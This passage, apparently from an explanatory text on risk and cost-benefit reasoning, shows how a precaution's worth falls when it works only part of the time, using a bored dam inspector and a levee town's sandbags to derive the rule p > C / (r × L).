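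Precautions also use up money and attention. At the dam's threshold of one in a million, 999,999 of every million checks find nothing. The checks are still worth $100 each if the engineer stays alert. But if the engineer gets bored and overlooks half of the mistakes, each check prevents only half as much loss, and the threshold doubles to two in a million. In general, if a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L only a share r of the time, it is worth taking when:

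p > C / (r × L)

Suppose the levee town has called out its volunteers so often that enough of them now turn up to save it only one time in five. If it still spends $1 million on sandbags each time, its threshold for buying them rises from a 2 percent chance of a flood to 10 percent, so a 5 percent chance no longer justifies the expense.
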